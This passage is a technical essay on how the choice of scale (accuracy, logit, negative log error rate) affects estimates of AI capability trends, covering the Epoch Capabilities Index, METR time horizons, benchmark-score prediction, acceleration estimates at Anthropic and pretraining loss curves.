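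The slope matters just as much near saturation. When ability is far above the difficulty, the error rate is about exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b)), so

y ≈ 0.434 α_b (C_m − D_b)

The negative log score then rises linearly with ability, but at a different rate on each benchmark. Going from 90% to 99% takes 11 index points on ARC-AGI and 30 on WeirdML. At the recent pace of 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports, that would take about ten months on ARC-AGI and two years on WeirdML.

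The same system can have very different numbers of nines on two equally difficult benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set the index's record of 174 in November 2026. At that level, the formula predicts a score of 99.8% (2.6 nines) on ARC-AGI and 91% (1.0 nines) on WeirdML.

Treating a nine as the same amount of progress on every benchmark means using one fixed slope for all of them. This does no harm on a single benchmark, where the slope only sets the unit. But in an average of y over ARC-AGI and WeirdML, ARC-AGI would contribute about 2.6 times as much as WeirdML to the rise near the top, because its slope is steeper.

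The scores determine the ability scale only up to a shift and a stretch. If we add 10 to every ability and difficulty, the differences between them stay the same. If we double every ability and difficulty and halve every slope, the product of slope and difference stays the same. Neither change affects the predictions, so someone has to choose the zero and the unit.

Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of pronoun interpretation, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current index instead places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this index, a model at 174 leads GPT-5 by 1.2 times as much as GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that ratio stays the same however the scale is shifted or stretched. We can't conclude that the model is 16% more capable than GPT-5, because shifting the scale would change the percentage.

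### Does the logistic curve fit near the top?

Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped linear curve, on which accuracy rises in a straight line with ability until it reaches 100% and then stays there. The logistic and clipped linear curves were each fitted with 253 parameters. In a tenfold cross-validation, which predicts each tenth of the scores from the other nine, the mean squared error was 0.0098 for the logistic curve and 0.0095 for the clipped line, a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. The logistic curve did slightly better on the Akaike criterion, so neither curve is clearly better.

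The two curves nevertheless differ greatly near 100% accuracy. If they are equally steep at 50% accuracy, going from 50% to 90% takes 1.4 times as much ability on the logistic curve as on the clipped line, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes 64 times as much. The comparison hardly tests this difference, because it scores predictions by squared error in accuracy. Predicting 98% for a system that scores 99% adds the same squared error as predicting 50% for a system that scores 51%, and both errors are small compared with the typical error of 10 points.

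Another check used METR's time horizons as an outside measure. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from estimated ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, getting an R² of 0.85. The logit of GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. The ability estimate and the single-benchmark predictors both use the logit, so the result supports combining benchmarks rather than any one transform.

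The same paper tested whether the method could detect a doubling in the rate of progress. It simulated systems whose ability rose at a steady rate until a chosen date and twice as fast afterwards, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the original rate. Each system took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. When noise was moderate and every system sped up, the method detected the change within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average.

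This result offers limited reassurance, even apart from the 38% false alarm rate. The simulated scores came from the same logistic curve that the method then fitted, so the test could not show whether that curve was wrong. The simulation also discarded scores below 5% or above 95%, which removed the range where the negative log score is most useful. Epoch AI adds that real accelerations may be more gradual than the single sharp break in the simulation.

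### The Bayesian index and perfect scores

In November 2026 Epoch replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say the change was made to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The new method keeps the logistic formula but treats noise differently, which matters for saturated benchmarks.

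The new version assumes that scores scatter around the predicted value μ with a standard deviation of 2s√(μ(1 − μ)). Here s is the standard deviation at a predicted score of 50%, and it differs between benchmarks. If s is 10 points, the standard deviation shrinks to 2 points at a predicted score of 99%. A miss of a few points near 100% therefore counts for much more than it did under least squares.

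The scatter follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. This distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch clips all scores to the range from 0.1% to 99.9%. To see how much the clipping point matters, suppose we want to know whether a system's predicted score on a benchmark should be μ₁ or μ₂. In the beta distribution, the observed score x affects the log of the likelihood ratio only through the term

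((1 − 4s²) / 4s²) (μ₁ − μ₂) logit(x)

An observed score thus affects the evidence through its logit, which near 100% is almost proportional to its negative log score. When s is 0.1, the first factor is 24. Moving the clipping point for a perfect score from 99.9% to 99.99% then raises logit(x) by 2.3, which multiplies the likelihood of a predicted score of 99% relative to one of 90% by about 145, even though the questions and answers haven't changed.

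*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raised this problem less than two weeks after the change. Epoch reduces the effect by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so every model has evidence from the middle of the curve. But an index built from many benchmarks, like a chart of y, still has to assign a finite value to a perfect score.

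### Predicting missing benchmark scores

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compares transforms more directly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid half of each model's scores at random and predicted them from the remaining data. They combined seven transforms with twelve prediction methods and made about 20,000 test predictions for each combination.

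To make each prediction, the researchers transformed the percentage scores, rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, filled in the missing values, and then reversed the first two steps. All errors are therefore in percentage points, whichever transform was used. Otherwise, a transform that compresses the scale would appear to produce smaller errors.

The chosen method, BenchPress, predicts a transformed score as the sum of an overall level, a model offset, a benchmark offset, and a correction from two hidden factors. The table gives the lowest median error for each transform among the ten best combinations.

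| Transform | Lowest median absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
| Logit | 4.62 |
| Probit | 4.62 |
| Quantile (rank within the benchmark) | 4.66 |
| Raw score, square root, arcsinh, log(score + 1) | outside the ten best, so at least 4.67 |

Zeng and Papailiopoulos adopted the logit for BenchPress, though it tied with the probit to within a hundredth of a point. Regressions on probit scores had the lowest median percentage error, 7.7%, but left between 15% and 26% of the hidden scores without a prediction.

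The transform log(score + 1) stretches low scores and compresses high ones, so it is not the negative log of the error rate. The comparison therefore doesn't include that measure, and the logit approximates it only when scores are near 100%.

The quantile result is perhaps the most informative for choosing a scale. This transform keeps only the order of the models and discards the distances between their scores, yet its error was just 0.04 points larger. The ranking apparently contains most of the information in one benchmark that helps predict another.

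The rescaling step gives each benchmark its own unit, much as a fitted slope does, and most of the methods did worse without it. The negative log score lacks this adjustment if each added nine of accuracy counts the same on every benchmark.

The errors are too large to support many conclusions about the very top of the scale. For a system that scores 95%, an error of 4.6 points in either direction gives a range of 90.4% to 99.6%, or 1.0 to 2.4 nines. Some of this error comes from the published scores. Repeated runs can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and different testing software can change it by more than 5.

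BenchPress also tests the assumption that one number can summarise a system. Predictions were best with two factors, on both the raw and logit scales. The first factor follows general capability, and the second separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. In groups of benchmarks with scores for the same set of models, the two factors explained more than 90% of the variation. A single number therefore captures most of the pattern but misses systematic differences between kinds of work.

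The relationships between benchmarks seem fairly stable over time. For 27 newly released models, predictions based only on data from before each release and five of the new model's own scores had a median error of 4.83 points, not much worse than with randomly hidden scores.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizons express ability in an external unit, human working time. The usual model assumes that the logit of a system's success rate falls linearly with the logarithm of task length. Each doubling of task length then adds the same difficulty, whether the task takes two minutes or two hours.

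Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They wrote the success rate of system j on a task of t minutes as

logit(success rate) = α_j − β f(log₂ t)

where α_j is the system's ability, β is a slope shared by all systems, and f converts task length into difficulty. In the usual model f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allowed it to be any smooth curve that never falls. Their second model also gave each task its own difficulty and allowed for similarities between related tasks.

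The 79 families of related tasks were divided into five groups, and the results in each group were predicted from the other four. The predictions were scored with four rules, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave twelve measures. The rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Both flexible models had better point estimates than the straight line on all twelve measures. The straight line had itself beaten METR's original model, which gives every system a separate slope, on eleven of the twelve.

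The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is therefore only slightly harder for these systems than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it raises the difficulty much more, even though the two steps look the same size on METR's chart. Much of the improvement in prediction came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

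The estimated abilities α_j change much less. Once shifted and rescaled, they almost match the time horizons from the straight-line model, and do so more closely than the revised horizons do. METR's chart may therefore represent ability well on the logit scale, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the horizons.

The data also have weaknesses. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement of human time and used an expert's estimate. Repeated attempts add less information than independent ones would, because all of a system's attempts at the same task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

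All of these models predict the logit of the success rate and change only how they convert task length to difficulty. The better fit is evidence against difficulty being linear in the log of task length, but it isn't evidence for either the logit or the log of the error rate as the better transform of success rates.

### Estimating ability from correct answers

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. One response is to look at how systems solve easy problems instead of counting the few they miss.

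*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this idea on past models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, it treated a question as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. The prediction methods had access to a new model's transcripts, including its reasoning and tool use, but only for saturated questions it had answered correctly. They used these to predict the new model's ability on the remaining, harder questions, as measured by a logistic model similar to that of Ho and colleagues.

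Pairwise judging was the most successful method. A language model judged from transcripts which of two systems was more capable, and the researchers calibrated these judgments on older models of known ability. The table shows the mean squared error for 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline gives every target model the average ability of the older models.

| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Science | Mathematics | All domains |
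|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Measurable features, such as length | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Scoring one transcript at a time | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Text embeddings | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.01 |
| Baseline | 2.14 | 1.39 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 1.37 |

Pairwise judging reduced the overall error by a factor of 5.3 and was the only method significantly better than the baseline with all domains combined. Within individual domains, its advantage was significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress from one half-year to the next. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would be a harder test.

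Comparing two systems' correct solutions provides separate evidence about which is more capable. This is useful alongside the negative log score because the comparison doesn't use the last few errors, and wrong answer keys affect it much less.

The method failed badly on the first reasoning models. In mathematics, judges calibrated on models from late 2024 had a mean squared error of 0.24 for ordinary models released in early 2025 but 6.20 for the reasoning models, whose ability they underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error to 3.37, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

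Which parts of the transcripts are informative also depends on the domain. In coding, removing the reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62, but removing tool use had no effect. In cybersecurity, removing tool use raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79. Relying on reasoning could limit the method for commercial models, whose reasoning is often hidden. Still, pairwise judging without the reasoning beat the baseline for all six closed models in a coding test, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

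### The limits of predictive tests

Held-out data can show that one scale predicts better than another, or that a straight line stops fitting the results, as it did for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. But they can't show that equal steps on the better scale are equal gains in capability.

A change of variables in the formula of Ho and colleagues makes the reason clear. Let A = exp(C) be a new measure of ability and B = exp(D) a new measure of difficulty. The formula then becomes

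score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

This version predicts the same score for every system on every benchmark, so no data could favour either scale. But if C rises by the same amount each year, A grows exponentially, so whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends on which scale is used.

Nguyen and Fithian's result on time horizons has the same limit. They showed that a tenfold increase in task length does not always mean the same increase in difficulty, but the spacing of their difficulty scale itself comes from the logit. They call the question of whether equal differences between systems mean the same thing everywhere on a scale "comparability". A predictive test can show that two scales differ on this, but not which one is right.

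### A predictive test for the negative log score

The existing comparisons leave out the negative log score, but it would be fairly simple to test. For the first part of the test, an analyst would take benchmarks on which the best systems now exceed 90% and keep only the scores from before any system passed about 60%. The analyst would then fit a straight line over time on each scale and extend it to forecast the later scores on the same benchmark.

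The next table does this for a benchmark where accuracy rose from 40% to 60% in one year. It includes z = −log10(−ln a), the scale that the token argument supports.

| Scale on which the line is straight | Forecast after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 100.0% | impossible (120%) |
| Negative log score y | 73.3% | 82.2% | 88.1% |
| z | 75.2% | 85.3% | 91.5% |
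| Logit | 77.1% | 88.4% | 94.5% |

The forecasts have to be compared in accuracy, as in the table, because an error of 0.2 in y is not the same size as an error of 0.2 in the logit. After three years, the forecasts from y and the logit differ by more than 6 percentage points. On a test of 500 questions, that difference is 32 answers, which is far more than the sampling noise in the final score.

The noise in the early scores is a bigger problem. If both early scores also come from 500 questions, the third-year forecast plus or minus one standard error runs from 84.9% to 90.7% for y and from 91.5% to 96.4% for the logit. These ranges nearly touch, and at two standard errors they overlap. A single benchmark would rarely show which scale forecasts better, so the test needs many benchmarks or a longer series of early scores.

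Starting the test near saturation would not work. From scores of 90% and 95% in successive years, a straight line fitted to y forecasts 99.38% three years after the second score, and one fitted to the logit forecasts 99.44%. A benchmark would need about 50,000 questions to distinguish these forecasts.

The comparison also depends on the scoring rule. Squared error in accuracy gives almost no weight to differences near 100%, such as 99% versus 99.9%. The log score is a better choice. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed answers. Forecasting 98% when true accuracy is 99% lowers the expected log score about 16 times as much as forecasting 51% when true accuracy is 50%. The log score also handles perfect scores without clipping, because it uses the counts of right and wrong answers.

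The second part of the test would use scores on a saturated benchmark to predict scores on a harder one. The analyst would fit a straight line to the transformed scores of early systems tested on both, then use it to predict later systems' transformed scores on the harder benchmark from their transformed scores on the easier one. The line has to be straight because a flexible rising curve could undo any transform, and every scale would then predict equally well.

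Ho and colleagues' formula implies a straight line when both scores are in logits, so a fair comparison would also try y on both benchmarks. It should also test two simpler predictors, plain accuracy and each system's rank on the easy benchmark. If y predicts no better than rank, the distances between systems on the negative log scale add no useful information beyond their order.

The analyst should fix the list of benchmarks and the cut-off dates before looking at the later scores, to avoid choosing data that favors one scale. All scores on a benchmark should come from the same corrected version, because wrong answer keys can create a false slowdown.

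If y did best on the held-out data in the first part, that would mean error rates tend to fall exponentially even while systems still fail about half the questions. If z did best, that would support the token argument, which predicts an exponential fall only when scores are near 100%. If the logit did best, analysts would have a good reason to use it for any series that starts low, and could still describe scores above 90% in nines.

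## Estimates of acceleration in published capability trends

Analysts can also use forecasts to test the shape of a trend on a scale they have already chosen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML V2. All four use a logit or a logarithm, so none is capped at 100%.

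### Eight curves for four measures

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, t is time in years and the other letters are fitted constants (*a* is not accuracy here).

| Curve | Capability at time t |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | one straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | a straight line with at most one break, at a date the data determine |
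| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b exp(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

Adding constants to a curve never worsens its best fit to past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, forecast the later ones, then added one more result to the fit and repeated. The main criterion was the typical size of the forecast error over the following six months. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the first forecasts used data up to June 2024.

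On three of the four measures, several accelerating curves forecast better than a single straight line. The best across the three was the reasoning split, which treats reasoning models separately from other models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Because other accelerating curves also forecast well, Epoch AI does not commit to a precise growth rate.

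The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

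Frequent releases can look like rapid progress, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One used only record-setting models, and another used only the main numbered releases of three large developers. The other two converted the records to daily values, either holding the last record constant or drawing a line to the next one. All four led to the same broad conclusions. However, successive forecasts in the test share most of their data, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. The test also separates reasoning models from other models, although no reasoning models had been released at the start of the data.

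An analyst must choose a scale for time horizons before applying any of these tests. If the horizon doubles every seven months, its logarithm rises in a straight line, but the number of minutes gained per year more than triples annually. Plotting minutes would therefore show acceleration even if the doubling time never changed. On Epoch AI's logarithmic scale, acceleration means that the doubling time is getting shorter.

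ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor adds a constant to the logarithm of the horizon, so it doesn't change the slope of the trend. Errors that grow with task length could make the doubling time wrong. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

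Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. If ability rose steadily, the time horizon would therefore rise quickly as systems passed through this range and then slow down. A change of slope near either end of the range could come from the conversion of minutes into difficulty rather than from a change in how fast ability is improving.

### Guessing and ceilings in the WeirdML index

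Some WeirdML questions have a high score for guessing or a maximum below 100%. Epoch AI corrected for both before estimating ability, using

corrected score = max(0, (raw score − guessing score) / (maximum score − guessing score))

The rescaled score is 0% for a model that does no better than guessing and 100% for one that reaches the maximum. If guessing gives 25% and the maximum is 95%, a raw score of 90% becomes 92.9%, which raises its negative log score y from 1.00 to 1.15. A raw score of 94% becomes 98.6%, which raises y from 1.22 to 1.85.

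A small mistake about the maximum has a large effect on scores near it, as with subtracting wrong answer keys. If the true maximum is 96% instead of 95%, the corrected value of y for the raw score of 94% is 1.55 instead of 1.85.

The WeirdML index avoids the worst of this because Epoch AI fitted it by minimizing squared errors in the corrected scores rather than in their logits. A corrected score of 0 therefore causes no problem, and the logit is used only in the predicted curve. Uncorrected ceilings would have flattened the later scores and could have hidden an acceleration, so the correction also makes this explanation for the missing acceleration less likely.

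### How much faster did the index rise?

Estimates of the speed-up differ even for a single index. Epoch AI looked for one break in the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found a 90% acceleration in April 2024. The same analysis found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Epoch AI later compared types of model and found gains of 14 points a year for the best reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, a ratio of 2.3.

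These ratios would be much larger on the negative log scale. The table uses an example benchmark with a difficulty of 144 and a slope of 0.08 in the index's logistic formula. It shows how fast scores would rise when the index is at 130 and gaining 6 points a year, and when it is at 158 and gaining 14 points a year.

| Scale | Yearly gain at 130 | Yearly gain at 158 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.9 points | 20.8 points | 2.3 |
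| Logit | 0.48 | 1.12 | 2.3 |
| Negative log score y | 0.05 | 0.37 | 7.2 |

Accuracy on this benchmark is 25% at the earlier date and 75% at the later one. The bend in y around 50% therefore triples a speed-up that is already in the index. Accuracy happens to show the same speed-up as the logit here because the two scores are equally far from 50%.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR used unpublished data from inside Anthropic to examine whether the company was improving its models faster than before (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

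The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A page of third-party notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with scores on the public index.

METR's estimates of the speed-up, as Bot Mutiny reports them, are as follows.

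| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI slope since October 2025, relative to the earlier slope | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement on well-specified tasks | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The lower end of the range across analysis choices, 1.1, is much closer to no acceleration than the lower end of the confidence interval. A confidence interval takes the model, the data and the break as given, so it leaves out much of the relevant uncertainty.

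METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also notes that the benchmarks in AECI are increasingly saturated. Saturation could raise or lower the estimate, because wrong answer keys flatten the latest part of a trend, while a few lucky or near-perfect scores can steepen it.

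Bot Mutiny does not break down the range of 1.1 to 2.9 by analysis choice, but Anthropic's earlier calculations on the same kind of index show how much the breakpoint can change the ratio. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) reports these calculations, which come from the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a ratio of 1.86) with the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a ratio of 4.28) with the break at Opus 4.6.

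Moving the break by one model more than doubled the estimate because only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, and the later slope then depends almost entirely on one new model. An error of two index points over two months changes a slope by 12 points a year, which is nearly the earlier trend's entire slope.

A single jump can also look like a lasting change of pace. The same essay estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the earlier trend of 15.5 points a year, the two months between them would account for 2.6 of those 8 points, leaving a jump of 5.4. Suppose the jump came in the middle of the year from October 2025 to October 2026, and the pace was the same before and after it. A least-squares line through evenly spaced results from that year would have a slope of 23.6 points a year, 1.5 times the earlier trend.

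Unreleased models help distinguish the two explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no other change in pace. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which Mowshowitz thinks rules out that explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a change of slope, and found that the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the faster trend started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview.

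These re-plots reduce the speed-up but don't remove it. They also rest on few points with wide error bars, as dprkay acknowledges. The scale itself may also be a problem, according to dprkay. Benchmark designers respond to model progress, and developers respond to benchmarks, so an index built from the results may tend to form straight lines.

Estimates of acceleration also depend on whether the trend is measured for one company or for the whole field. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch index came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI led the field at the time, so its trend became the field's trend. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025 and took the lead. On this reading, each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, and the field as a whole did not speed up twice to reach four times its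 original pace. The later acceleration may simply reflect Anthropic's adoption of large-scale reasoning training.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, with substantial uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, METR reports, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

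### What depends on the ratio

The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for faster progress. To cross it, according to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company must observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of November 2026 that it had crossed the threshold, based on expected progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

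METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Cotra also uses the ratio to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers. Effective compute grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments, and in a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times, and more once new ideas become harder to find.

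The squaring magnifies any error in the ratio. On the same assumptions, an overall speed-up of 1.4 implies a labour speed-up of only 2.6 to 3.2. Across METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9, the implied labour speed-up runs from about 1.3 to 23. The calculation also assumes that index points are proportional to the logarithm of effective compute. If the relation is not linear, a doubled index slope does not mean that effective compute is growing twice as fast, and the labour figure changes too.

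### Pretraining loss

Loss also avoids the ceiling at 100%, because it measures how well a model predicts text and needs no right or wrong answers. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The figures are for base models, which have finished pretraining on text but have not yet had reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good answers. OpenAI expressed the loss as log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token. Perplexity itself is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

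Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to these figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

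Loss has no upper limit, but it cannot fall below the irreducible loss. An analyst therefore has to choose whether to plot the loss, its logarithm, or the logarithm of the reducible loss, which is the part above that minimum. If the reducible loss falls as a power of compute and compute grows exponentially, only the logarithm of the reducible loss gives a straight line over time. By the token argument, y also tracks this logarithm on a benchmark near saturation.

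The next table converts the two slopes from METR's fit to other scales. It assumes four years at the earlier rate and nine months at the later one, and compares the average slopes. The reducible loss at the break is hypothetical, because nobody knows the loss floor for OpenAI's code.

| Scale | Ratio of later to earlier slope |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.4 |
| Loss (log-perplexity) | 7.1 |
| Log of reducible loss, if 1.0 remained at the break | 7.9 |
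| Log of reducible loss, if 0.5 remained | 8.8 |
| Log of reducible loss, if 0.2 remained | 12.9 |

The fall in loss accelerates on every scale in the table, so the direction of the change is fairly secure. The size of the acceleration is less certain, and it depends about as much on the choice of scale as on the choice of fit. On the log scale, the acceleration is larger when the models are closer to the floor, because the same fall in loss removes a larger share of the loss remaining above it. Subtracting an estimated floor from the loss is therefore similar to correcting an error rate for wrong answer keys, since a small mistake in the amount subtracted matters most at the end of either series.

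A change in slope does not show what caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break coincides with OpenAI's return to scaling up pretraining after about two years of failing to do so. Two years of ordinary research, released together and followed by several increases in scale, could then produce the steep section without AI automation. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. gw accepts the break but disputes what it implies about future progress.

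Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers use loss to set common limits on progress. Each developer would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go further. According to Techkoll, METR reads the curve as showing that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may arise because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. When the early trend is nearly flat, even a modest later decline gives a large ratio between the two rates. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their curves are not directly comparable.

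Loss and the capability indices show progress speeding up at different times. Kaplan points out that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index but hardly changed the loss. In 2026, the loss for OpenAI's models seems to have begun falling much faster, but neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching break in trend.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models may also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example to reason before answering. The indices capture this skill because they let models use many tokens, but the loss of a base model does not. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in base-model loss at some times and mainly in their use of output tokens at others.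 This is a hypothesis, and the note received less review than METR's full reports. If the hypothesis is right, no transform of the loss will reproduce the trend in the index, because the two measure partly different things.

### ImageNet on three scales

The published studies mostly combine benchmarks on a scale fixed in advance, so they do not show how the choice of scale affects a single real series. The following calculation, which is not from those studies, shows the effect for the ImageNet competition. Its winning error rates are public, it ran every year from 2010 to 2017, and it ended close to saturation. A program got a photograph right if the correct label was among its five guesses.

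| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | Logit | Negative log score y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 71.8% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 74.2% | 1.06 | 0.59 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 83.6% | 1.63 | 0.79 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 88.3% | 2.02 | 0.93 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 2.63 | 1.17 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 96.4% | 3.30 | 1.45 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 97.0% | 3.48 | 1.52 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 97.7% | 3.77 | 1.65 |

Fitting a straight line to each half of the series gives the slopes below, with standard errors after the ± sign. The calculation treats the competitions as exactly one year apart.

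| Scale | Slope 2010–2013 | Slope 2014–2017 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (points a year) | 5.9 ± 0.9 | 1.4 ± 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Logit | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.94 |
| Negative log score y | 0.134 ± 0.023 | 0.150 ± 0.029 | 1.12 |

The estimated change in pace depends on the scale. On accuracy, progress slowed to a quarter of its earlier pace, a difference several times its standard error. Progress slowed slightly on the logit scale and sped up slightly on y, but both changes are well within the noise. The logit and y results are therefore consistent with steady progress, and no scale gives good evidence of acceleration.

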